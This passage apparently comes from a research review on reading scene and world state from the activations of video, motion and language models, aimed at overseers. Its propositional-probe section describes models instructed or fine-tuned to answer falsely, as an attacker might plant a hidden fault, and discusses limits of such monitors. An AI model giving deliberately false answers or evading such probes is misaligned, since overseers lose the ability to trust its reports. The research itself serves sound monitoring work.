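The small overlap does not rule out a physics engine, because a program could calculate plausibility from velocity and store the answer in a separate variable, without the two variables overlapping. But given this result, an overseer should not assume that the rest of a network relies on a motion variable found by a probe. Joseph and colleagues caution that diffusion models may be organised differently. The generators that Kneifl and colleagues edited are similar in one way, since a single averaged push was not enough to change the direction of motion.

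### 3D structure across frames

*How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* tests whether a model's activations contain a scene description that holds across viewpoints. It uses the activations for four frames of a video to predict a depth map for each frame, the camera's position and orientation relative to the first frame, and a point map, which gives the 3D position of every visible pixel in a coordinate system shared by all four frames.

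The probe is a four-layer transformer, much more powerful than a weighted sum, so the researchers needed to know how much it could work out by itself. They also applied it to DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, so the probe must do all the comparison between frames. At the other extreme, they applied it to Fast3R, a network trained specifically to produce 3D points from several images. The labels came from VGGT, a 3D reconstruction network that received every frame of the clip.

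They used about 11,000 videos that circle a single object and 6,000 of large, cluttered scenes, and held out a tenth of each set for testing. The table gives errors in relative units. The camera score runs from 0 to 1. It rises with the share of frame pairs for which the probe gets the camera's rotation and direction of travel right, averaged over error tolerances of up to 30 degrees.

| Network | Objects: point error | Objects: camera score | Scenes: point error | Scenes: depth error | Scenes: camera score |
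|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.559 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | 0.284 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 0.262 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Wan came close to Fast3R on objects and beat it on scenes, although Wan wasn't trained on 3D data. Fast3R had trained on the collection of object videos but not on the scenes, which probably explains part of the difference. DINOv2 did reasonably well on depth but badly on points and cameras, so the other networks must supply something about the relation between frames that the probe can't easily calculate itself. When the researchers retested four of the networks with a probe half as wide, their order stayed the same.

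Generating videos is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. V-JEPA, an encoder, beat CogVideoX on points and cameras in both collections. Larger models weren't always better either. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters reduced Wan's point error by 23%, but going from 2 to 5 billion raised CogVideoX's by 2%. The larger Wan had also trained on additional high-quality video, so size may not explain all of its improvement. The comparison doesn't include a probe of the compressed latent, so we can't tell how much of the 3D information each generator's transformer added.

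The paper also gives a reason to distrust tests that match points by the similarity of their activations. A diffusion model receives different random noise at every position, so its activations for the same corner of a table can differ between two frames even if a probe can recover the corner's 3D position from both. When diffusion models and other networks had the same probe error, the diffusion models matched points less accurately. El Banani and colleagues reported that Stable Diffusion matched points poorly across large changes in viewing angle, and this result may therefore understate what it represents about 3D structure.

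Most of this evidence comes from open models, but *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) used the activations of Veo 3, a closed generator made by the researchers' employer, Google DeepMind. They kept its weights fixed and trained a readout network with about 23 million parameters to predict depth in indoor videos. The average error was 7.5% of the true depth, compared with 8.4% for the best earlier result from a video network with fixed weights. For camera movement, the error was 1.10, about the same as DINOv2's 1.08. DINOv2 processes frames separately, so a readout that combines frames can evidently do much of this task itself.

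The best readings came from layers about 75 to 80% of the way through Veo 3, at noise levels of 30 to 60%. King and colleagues also compared each layer of the generators with other vision and language networks, measuring whether both represent the same videos as similar. In Wan 2.2, the agreement peaked about a quarter of the way through. In Veo 3, it peaked twice, once early and once late. An overseer who has found the right layer in one generator would therefore have to search again in the next.

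## Reading described situations from language models

A written story has a scene state too: who is where, who holds what, and what has changed since the story began. Much of this is never stated in the text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a chest that contains only an old key. After the sentence "You pick up the key", the chest is empty, though the text doesn't say so. The story can continue with someone using the key, but not with someone taking an apple out of the chest.

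Li and colleagues write such a state as a list of propositions, like contains(chest, key), each of which is true, false or unknown given the text so far. A program can update this list after every sentence, so a probe for text can have exact labels, whereas probes for depth in generated pictures had to rely on another model's estimates.

### Objects that change

Li and colleagues trained two existing language models, BART and T5, to continue two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of an adventure game in which a player opens containers and picks things up. After training, the researchers kept the models' weights fixed and fitted probes.

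Both models have an encoder, which processes the whole text before the model writes anything. The activations at a beaker's first mention can therefore reflect instructions that come later. For each beaker, the researchers averaged the activations over its initial description to get h. They also put every possible state into words, such as "the third beaker has 2 red", and ran each sentence through the same encoder to get a vector e. The probe picks the state with the highest score:

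score = (Wh) · e

Only the weights W are fitted. A similar probe labels each TextWorld proposition true, false or unknown. In the table, an object counts as correct only if the probe labels all its propositions correctly, and a whole state counts as correct only if every object in it is correct.

| Method | Alchemy: objects | Alchemy: whole states | TextWorld: objects | TextWorld: whole states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
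| Probe of T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe of T5 without the extra training on these texts | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Probe of a network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |
| Always give the most common state | 32.4% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 1.8% |

T5's activations contain information about the final state that is not found in the starting state or in a random network's activations. Most of this information comes from T5's original training on general text. The advantage in Alchemy is modest, because guessing that no beaker has changed is already correct for 63% of beakers, and the probe improves on that by only 13 percentage points.

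To test whether the models use this information, Li and colleagues wrote pairs of texts with the same starting contents. One text ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. They then replaced the first text's activations at the second beaker's description with those from the other text. Neither text described two empty beakers, but after the replacement 75% of T5's continuations were consistent with both being empty. Without it, 38% were for one text and 29% for the other. The model's representation of a beaker's contents can therefore be edited as well as decoded, at least in a model trained on such texts.

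*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) was less favourable. It judged similar models by their predictions instead of by probes, and suggested that they either don't capture the state of the world or don't use it. The beaker edits are evidence against the second possibility, but a quarter of the edited continuations still used a beaker that should have been empty.

### Joining names to facts

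With two people in a story, it isn't enough to find "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" in the activations. An overseer also needs to know who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models mark the pairs by adding matching vectors to the activations:

- activations at "Alice" = vector for Alice + name marker 1
- activations at "Laos" = vector for Laos + country marker 1
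- activations at "Bob" = vector for Bob + name marker 2
- activations at "Peru" = vector for Peru + country marker 2

They tested this on LLaMA, an open-weight model, with similar texts. Swapping the markers of the two names cut the model's accuracy from at least 99% to at most 1%, because it gave each person the other's country. Swapping the countries' markers had almost the same effect. When they swapped both, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%.

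Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a way to read whole propositions from a language model. They used Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and a small closed world of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. They fitted one probe for each of these four categories and joined the results, which avoided fitting thousands of probes, one for every combination of a person and a fact.

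The country probe's direction for each country is the average of the activations that represent that country, minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and returns the country with the highest result, or nothing if no result passes a threshold. The other three probes work the same way.

To join the results, Feng and colleagues measure how well the markers at two tokens, s and t, match:

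d(s, t) = Σ σᵢ² (bᵢ · h_s)(bᵢ · h_t), summed over 50 directions bᵢ

Here h_s and h_t are the activations at the two tokens, and σᵢ measures how strongly direction bᵢ affects the pairing. These 50 directions form the binding subspace. The method then assigns each country, food or occupation to the name with the highest d.

Given the text "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru," the name probe detects Alice and Bob, the country probe detects Laos and Peru, and neither detects anything at "lives" or "in". Suppose for simplicity that the binding subspace has two equally weighted directions, and that the activations along them are (0.9, 0.1) for Alice, (0.8, 0.2) for Laos, (0.1, 0.9) for Bob and (0.2, 0.7) for Peru.

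| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Laos | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 | 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 |
| Peru | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65 |

The method assigns Laos to Alice and Peru to Bob, which gives LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). It chooses the relation "lives in" only because Laos and Peru are countries, so it would give the same output for a text in which Alice had just left Laos.

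The researchers could have found the binding subspace by fitting it to labelled pairs, but it might then have worked only on texts like those used for the fitting. They looked instead for directions that change the model's own answers:

1. Take a text about two people and move both names' markers to their midpoint, then do the same for both countries. The model can no longer tell the pairs apart, and the right country gets a probability of about 0.5.
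2. Push one name's activations in a direction x and its country's in a direction y, and push the other pair the opposite way.
3. Measure F(x, y), the average probability of the right answer. It rises above 0.5 if x and y match.
4. Calculate the second derivative of F with respect to x and y. This is a matrix that shows which directions match, and its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120, form the binding subspace.

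As a check, the researchers exchanged only this part of the activations between two names in texts about three people. The model's answers switched accordingly, although the search had used only texts about two people. Exchanging random subspaces of any size could not switch the pairing without also switching the names themselves.

### When the model's answers are wrong

Each test text gave the country, favourite food and occupation of two people, six propositions in all. Feng and colleagues fitted the category probes on simple template sentences, then tested the method on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact.

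They then made the model's answers unreliable, either by putting the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text or by training the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, as an attacker might to plant a hidden fault. The score in the table is the number of propositions that the output and the truth share, divided by the number that appear in either. If five of six propositions are right and one is wrong, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

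| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, with the instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with the instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with the instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The instruction made the model's answers much less accurate but hardly affected the probes. Training the model to answer wrongly reduced the probes' accuracy more, but they could still recover most of the facts. This is the clearest case so far in which a generator's activations were a better guide to the scene than its output.

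However, both tests may be unusually favourable to the probes. A model that reliably avoids the right answer has to work out something about it, so one would expect to find that information in the activations. A model that answers wrongly because it has misunderstood the text might contain no correct version for a probe to read. Feng and colleagues' third test suggests this happens. Their texts stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. The model's answers tended towards the stereotype, and so did the probes' readings, though significantly less. The researchers conclude that bias affects both how the model builds its description and how it uses that description to answer.

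The readings are also less complete than the scores suggest. The probes got all six propositions right in 97% of the template texts, but in only 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish stories. After the model was trained to answer wrongly, this fell to 9%.

Unusual word order causes further errors. Some texts introduced Alice and Bob, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right in 44% of these texts, where independent guesses would get 25%. The probes usually erred by assigning both countries to one person, and forbidding this raised the share to 76%. With three people, the measure d didn't clearly separate the second from the third. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models, reports that position-based markers become unreliable in the middle of a long text, where models rely more on other signals. A method that reads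 only one kind of marker might therefore miss pairings that the model can still retrieve.

The largest gap for an overseer is that the text stated every fact, so anyone who read it could have caught the false answers without a probe. The experiments show that a readout can stay accurate when the model answers falsely, but they don't test whether it can recover a fact that the overseer can't see.

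### Maps of places and dates

Language models also contain facts from their training that their input doesn't mention. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama 2 models and fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token of each name. Probes on the largest model predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of 0.91, and the years in which historical figures died with an R² of 0.84. For places within New York City, most of them much more obscure, the R² was only 0.36.

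Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could locate places well even if the model represented only which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put every town at the centre of its country. They therefore left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. It often put the missing country in roughly the right direction but not in the right place, which they count as weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

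Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how much this shortcut could explain. The correct country of each place is enough on its own to give an R² of 0.96 to 0.97, higher than any Llama 2 model reached. Barenholtz also fitted the same kind of probe to static word vectors, without any network processing the place names. These vectors are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to appear near each other.

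| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Static vectors for the words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Static vectors for the place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Much of the map is thus available from word associations alone. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically why simple statistics of which words occur together are enough to produce map-like and timeline-like shapes in word vectors. Llama 2 is still much more precise than the static vectors. But when Barenholtz held out whole continents, every kind of probe did worse than guessing the average location.

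Even a perfect map would differ from a scene state. Paris has the same latitude in every story, so a model can store it once in its weights. If Alice flies from Paris to Lima, the map stays the same and only the link between Alice and a city changes. Gurnee and Tegmark say their maps are not a dynamic causal world model, though they think such a model would need them as ingredients.

### Keeping up with many changes

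The propositional probes don't cover changes either, since nobody in those texts moves or changes jobs. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts that list the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved between boxes. Each text ends with a question about what one box contains. Most of the experiments used CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters.

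If the model kept an inventory as it went along, a probe should find the location of every object at the end of the text. Linear probes at the last token before the answer located fewer than 30% of the objects mentioned, where chance is about 12%. When the probes only had to classify whether an object was in the box in question, they were right almost 90% of the time, where chance is 50%. Tang and colleagues also looked for intermediate states after each change and in successive layers, but found none. They conclude that the model collects the relevant facts in parallel once the question arrives.

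This differs from the result for BART and T5, but those models also work differently. CodeLlama processes text from left to right, so its activations at a box's first mention can't reflect later changes. BART and T5 could encode the final state at the first mention, and they had extra training on the texts. Another model might also represent the state in a form that a linear probe at one token can't extract. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trained models specifically to follow repeated rearrangements of objects and found that they did combine the steps. In one method, the models merge neighbouring rearrangements until a single overall rearrangement remains. Tang and colleagues suspect that ordinary text makes this unnecessary because it names each object as it moves.

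The shortcut causes predictable mistakes. CodeLlama handles a removal by marking the object as gone, regardless of which box it was in. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that it would err when told to remove a hat from Box 0 that was actually in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark from the activations restored the object in about two thirds of CodeLlama's failures.

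The probes also found a correct record of which box an object had left. This record was strongest at the box's number and faded as the changes accumulated. Erasing it there didn't affect the model's answers, so an overseer who read it would get a more accurate account of the scene than the one the model uses to answer.

Tracking has improved since the early papers. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-3.5, Mixtral and Llama 3 8B lose track after a certain number of updates, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B can keep up if they write down the intermediate states. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports better-than-human tracking in naturalistic stories. Written notes help because each step depends on a shorter stretch of text. They also let an overseer read part of the scene state without a probe, though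 the notes can still be wrong or differ from what the model represents.

When tracking fails, the errors can be easy to overlook. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested ChatGPT on long series of instructions and found that the growing number of errors came mainly from objects that a step should have left unchanged. The model either kept an earlier mistake or changed a correct value for no reason. An overseer who checked only the objects named in the latest step would miss most of the errors.

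## Checking what a probe shows that the output does not

A probe can be accurate on unseen cases without giving an overseer any new information about the generator. The probe may compute the answer itself from activations that merely preserve the input. Or the fact may already be available in the generator's input or output, where an overseer could find it without a probe.

### When the probe learns the task

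In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they built a control task by drawing a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and keeping it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these made-up tags, so a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

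Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

On the real task the three probes are almost equally accurate. But the largest one can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking it made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

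Kneifl and colleagues shuffled the labels between clips, which is a less demanding check than a control task. Shuffling removes any connection between a clip and its label, so even a very flexible probe should fail on unseen clips. It therefore catches mistakes in the procedure, such as test clips that leak into training. A control task gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. A probe that memorises these tags can predict them in new sentences, so its score shows how much it can memorise.

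The right control depends on which shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early states work more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far into the reasoning a state occurred. The researchers therefore also shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of their main probes beat this control.

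Selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for success on a control task. A language model's activations contain the identity of each word, which determines its random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that counts the bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, including the bits that describe the probe, so a probe that memorises adds its own complexity to the total. Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues present them as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

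### What processing can add

Even a very selective probe may find only what the input already contained. What a gap between the scores of an activation probe and an input probe means depends on a theorem called the data-processing inequality: no calculation on some data can increase the information that the data carry about anything else. In symbols, for any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, for someone with unlimited computing power.

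Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, applies this to a single denoising step. Let y be a fact about the finished output, x̂ the clean estimate, h all the activations of one layer, z the noisy input and c the text prompt. Then

I(y; x̂) ≤ I(y; h, z) ≤ I(y; z, c)

The left-hand inequality holds because the network computes the clean estimate from the activations and the noisy input, so the estimate can't contain information about the outcome that they lack. (If the prompt also enters later layers, it belongs in the middle term.) The right-hand inequality holds because the network computes the activations from the noisy input and the prompt, so the activations can't contain more information about the outcome than those inputs do.

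In this sense, every diffusion model's activations hold at least as much information as its output, and no layer adds information to the input. A probe of the activations can still be much more accurate than a probe of the input, because real probes have limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare this to intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages, which determine the opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. Decrypting the messages makes the plans readable without adding mutual information.

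Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted readouts, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any readout f in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(y | x)

Usable information is the reduction in this loss from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase it.

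Suppose half the clips in a set are ordinary and half contain an impossible event. In an ordinary clip, some number in the compressed latent stays constant. In an impossible clip, it jumps by +1 if an object appears from nowhere or by −1 if an object vanishes, and the two events are equally common. The best linear probe gives the jump no weight, because any weight that helped with the appearances would hurt just as much with the disappearances, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a layer computes the absolute value of the jump, a linear probe on that value can classify every clip, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

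### Measuring what a layer adds

Comparing separate scores for a layer and a baseline can also hide what the layer contributes. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) imagine a layer that encodes part of speech only for words whose spelling leaves it ambiguous. Such words are rare, so a probe of this layer would do worse than a probe of the words themselves, even though the layer supplies the information the words lack. Hewitt and colleagues instead fit one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and the layer together, then report the difference in performance. Part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, another language model, but with this method they found that only the part already available from the word itself fades.

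Ghorbani uses the clean estimate as the baseline. For predictions scored by squared error, he shows that a gain in R² converts directly into usable information:

usable information added = ½ ln[(1 − R² of estimate alone) / (1 − R² of estimate and layer)]

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For example, raising R² from 0.40 to 0.48 gives ½ ln(0.60/0.52), or about 0.07 nats. The same rise from 0.90 to 0.98 gives about 0.80 nats, because it removes four fifths of the remaining error.

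### A test on generated movement

Ghorbani wanted to show that generators of human movement contain physical knowledge that their output lacks, and to use that knowledge to stop bad samples early. He chose two text-to-motion diffusion models, MDM and MotionDiffuse, which turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into six seconds of joint positions. Neither model uses a physics simulator, so the bodies they generate sometimes hover above the ground.

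These models suit the question because a program can calculate the physical facts exactly from the joints, both in the finished motion and in the clean estimate at any step:

- Dynamic balance is how far the centre of mass, shifted in the direction it is moving, lies inside or outside the area under the feet.
- A body is in flight when neither foot touches the ground.
- The fall rate comes from fitting a parabola to the height of the centre of mass while the body is in the air. For a real jump it should be near 9.81 m/s².
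- A body floats if it is unsupported for at least 0.2 seconds with a fall rate below 2 m/s².

On 1,801 clips of real people, the program found floating in only 0.09% of frames, so the thresholds seem reasonable.

The main runs produced 9,000 motions from 250 prompts. MotionDiffuse generated 3,000 of them, and two versions of MDM, one taking 50 denoising steps and the other 1,000, generated 3,000 each. Another 8,820 motions came from prompts about jumping. Ghorbani recorded every layer at six points during generation, whereas the video studies fed existing clips into their models.

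The table gives results for the 50-step MDM after 20% of the denoising steps. Every score is about the finished motion, on prompts that were not used to train the readout.

| What predicts the finished motion | Dynamic balance (R²) | In flight (AUC) | Fall rate of jumps (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact, calculated from the clean estimate | 0.784 | 0.876 | 0.152 |
| Linear probe of the clean estimate | 0.767 | 0.944 | 0.183 |
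| Linear probe of one layer | 0.850 | 0.977 | 0.374 |
| Tuned readout of the clean estimate | 0.889 | 0.976 | 0.351 |
| Tuned readout of one layer | 0.863 | 0.971 | 0.427 |
| Tuned readout of both | 0.889 | 0.972 | 0.428 |

The top three rows show the ordinary comparison, and they suggest hidden knowledge of all three facts. For the other rows, Ghorbani tried linear readouts and five configurations of a small neural network, and kept whichever did best on separate validation prompts. The readout of the clean estimate also received the physical facts calculated from that estimate. The combined readout could ignore the layer, so the extra inputs would not put it at a disadvantage.

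With this equal treatment, the advantage for balance and flight disappeared. Adding a layer to the clean estimate gained at most 0.01 in any of the three models. In MotionDiffuse, dynamic balance was easier to read from the estimate than from the layer, with an R² 0.12 higher.

A finding of no gain is convincing only if the test could have detected one. To check this, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the layer's activations, just strong enough to raise a linear readout's R² by 0.005. The test detected the signal for balance. For flight, the AUC was already so close to 1 that it barely moved, but a score that compared only motions from the same prompt at the same moment did reveal the signal. The layer's real activations did not improve that score either. This comparison also excludes any gain from identifying the prompt, which matters because a request for a jump makes flight likely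 whatever the model represents.

The fall rate of jumps is the exception. Adding a layer raised R² by about 0.08 in both versions of MDM, a gain of 0.063 nats in the 50-step version. The clean estimate already showed the body in the air in 92% of the relevant frames, so the layer did more than indicate when the jump would happen. Giving the readout the text prompt or the whole motion at once did not remove the gain. By 40% of the process the gain had fallen to 0.043, and by 60% it was below 0.02. In MotionDiffuse the gain was only 0.025, and it vanished in one of two repeats of the fitting.

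For floating, the layers added almost nothing on the jumping prompts. In the main runs they raised AUC by up to 0.034, but few of those prompts produced any airborne bodies, so the readouts had few examples to learn from.

Changing the amount of training data can reverse such comparisons. In an earlier pilot with 64 prompts, balance calculated from the clean estimate scored 0.832, and the best linear probe of a layer scored 0.814. The calculation needs hardly any training data, but the probe had to fit 512 weights, so it did better than the calculation only once it had somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts.

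The clean estimate was enough by itself for stopping bad samples. When it showed floating after 20% of the steps, the finished motion floated about 80% of the time, and checking for floating at that point caught roughly half of all floating motions. A probe trained on the layers saved about as much computation as this check, 4% to 11%.

### Do video generators know more than they show?

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* argues that video diffusion models construct the signal for physical plausibility themselves, because probes read it from the activations but did no better than guessing on the compressed latent. By the data-processing inequality, though, the activations can't contain more information about a clip than its latent and the prompt do. The signal must have been in the latent in a form that the probe didn't detect.

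Ghorbani looked for it in the 360 development clips of IntPhys, which he compressed with Wan's autoencoder. The original code didn't include the probe of the latent, so he rebuilt it from the paper's description by averaging the latent over the whole clip. This average discards the order of the frames, so a clip in which a ball vanishes halfway can have the same average as one in which it appears halfway.

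He then divided each frame of the latent into a grid of four by four regions and tried several linear readouts.

| What the linear readout gets | Right about single clips | Right about pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole clip | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| Each region at each moment | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| Size of the change in each region between moments | 61.8% | 77.9% |

In the right-hand column, the readout only has to score the possible clip of a pair higher than the impossible one. Guessing gives 50% in both columns. Taking the size of a change means dropping its plus or minus sign, as in the example of the vanishing object. This one fixed nonlinearity was enough to make plausibility readable. Ghorbani shuffled the labels 1,000 times, and a similar readout never did as well with the shuffled labels as with the true ones.

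This refutes the claim that the latent lacks the signal, but the network may still do something useful. Wan's activations allowed 81% accuracy on single clips, while Ghorbani's best readout of the latent reached only 62%, though the 81% figure also covers a second benchmark. The network seems to make the information about plausibility much more usable without adding to it.

Kneifl and colleagues' result for gravity should be interpreted similarly, because averaging their input discarded most of the ball's path. But they averaged the activations in the same way, so the network must have converted the order of the frames into something that averaging doesn't remove.

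Both studies used clips the models had not generated, so they also don't establish that a generator's activations contain information missing from its output. Even if a probe detects an impossible event in a supplied clip, the activations might not reveal the mistake when the model generates such an event itself. Testing this would require comparing the activations with the clean estimate in the same run. Ghorbani did this for movement and calls the same test on a video generator the natural next step.

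His result may not carry over to video generators. MDM has eight layers and outputs joint positions, and a formula gives balance from those positions. A video generator is far larger, and its clean estimate is a compressed latent that somebody must decode and search for objects before calculating anything. An overseer who doesn't know which transformation to apply to the latent may be much better off with a linear probe of the activations, even if the activations contain no extra information. Ghorbani trained a small neural network to judge plausibility from the latent, and with about 290 training clips it got only 54% of pairs right.

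His tests also cover only facts about the finished motion, and the output must eventually show those facts. But in the SmartVault, the predicted footage, and so the clean estimate, may never show that the diamond is gone.

### Five checks, applied to depth in images

Ghorbani recommends five checks before concluding that a generator represents more than its output shows. These checks apply directly to Chen and colleagues' finding that a probe could recover a picture's depth from Stable Diffusion's activations several steps before a depth program could recover it from the decoded image.

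1. Read the clean estimate as carefully as the activations, and report what each layer adds to it. Chen and colleagues' depth program received images decoded from the partly noisy latent instead, so some or all of the probe's lead might disappear with the clean estimate. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* did compare its probes with the decoded clean estimate, but, as Ghorbani notes, it read the estimate with a ready-made evaluator and not with an equally tuned readout.
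2. Compare outputs that share a prompt, and vary the amount of training data. Chen and colleagues used a different prompt for each image, so a probe could gain from recognising a hotel room and predicting the usual depths of one. Generating several images per prompt would separate the two. They fitted the probes on 246 images, which may be few for a fair comparison, although each image supplies many cells.
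3. Try simple transformations of the input before concluding that it lacks the fact. The autoencoder's activations gave poor depth readings even at the last step. But the depth labels came from running a program on the decoded image, so the finished latent must determine them completely. The poor readings show only that a linear probe couldn't extract them.
4. Find out what makes the target vary. In Ghorbani's main runs, a score for gravity mostly measured whether bodies floated or fell, and not how fast they fell. A depth score could similarly come mostly from the floor being near and the background far. Scoring depth within a single object would test for finer knowledge.
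5. If the aim is to stop bad samples early, compare the probe with a score of the decoded preview, and report how much a perfect detector would save. For floating motions, even a perfect detector would have saved only 7% to 23% of the computation. An overseer who wanted to reject images with an impossible layout would need the same two figures, and Chen and colleagues had no reason to measure them, because they were studying how the model represents a scene.

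## Testing whether the generator uses what the probe reads

A fact can pass all of these checks and still play no part in producing the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a clear case in very small language models trained on strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). To close the right bracket, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could read the depth, the number of brackets currently open, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder tests. Erasing the depth directions from the activations did not lower accuracy in those tests. But blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link.

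Another experiment suggested that the erased directions help determine where attention goes. So it is safer to conclude that the model can do without these directions than that it never uses them.

Erasing a fact tests whether the network depends on it. Replacing the fact with a different value is a more informative test, because the output should then change in a specific way. Researchers can score the result only if they know the right output for the changed scene, so much of this work uses games and simple simulations.

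### A board learned from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is where.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, giving it only the list of squares played. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The error rate rose only to 0.02% when they excluded from training all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

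Li and colleagues then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the model uses this representation of the board, they picked one piece and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves as errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

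The edits cut the errors from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. This is strong evidence that the model computes moves from a board, because it can't have memorised what follows from a position that never occurs. The edits had to continue through the later layers, which otherwise used unedited activations and partly restored the original piece.

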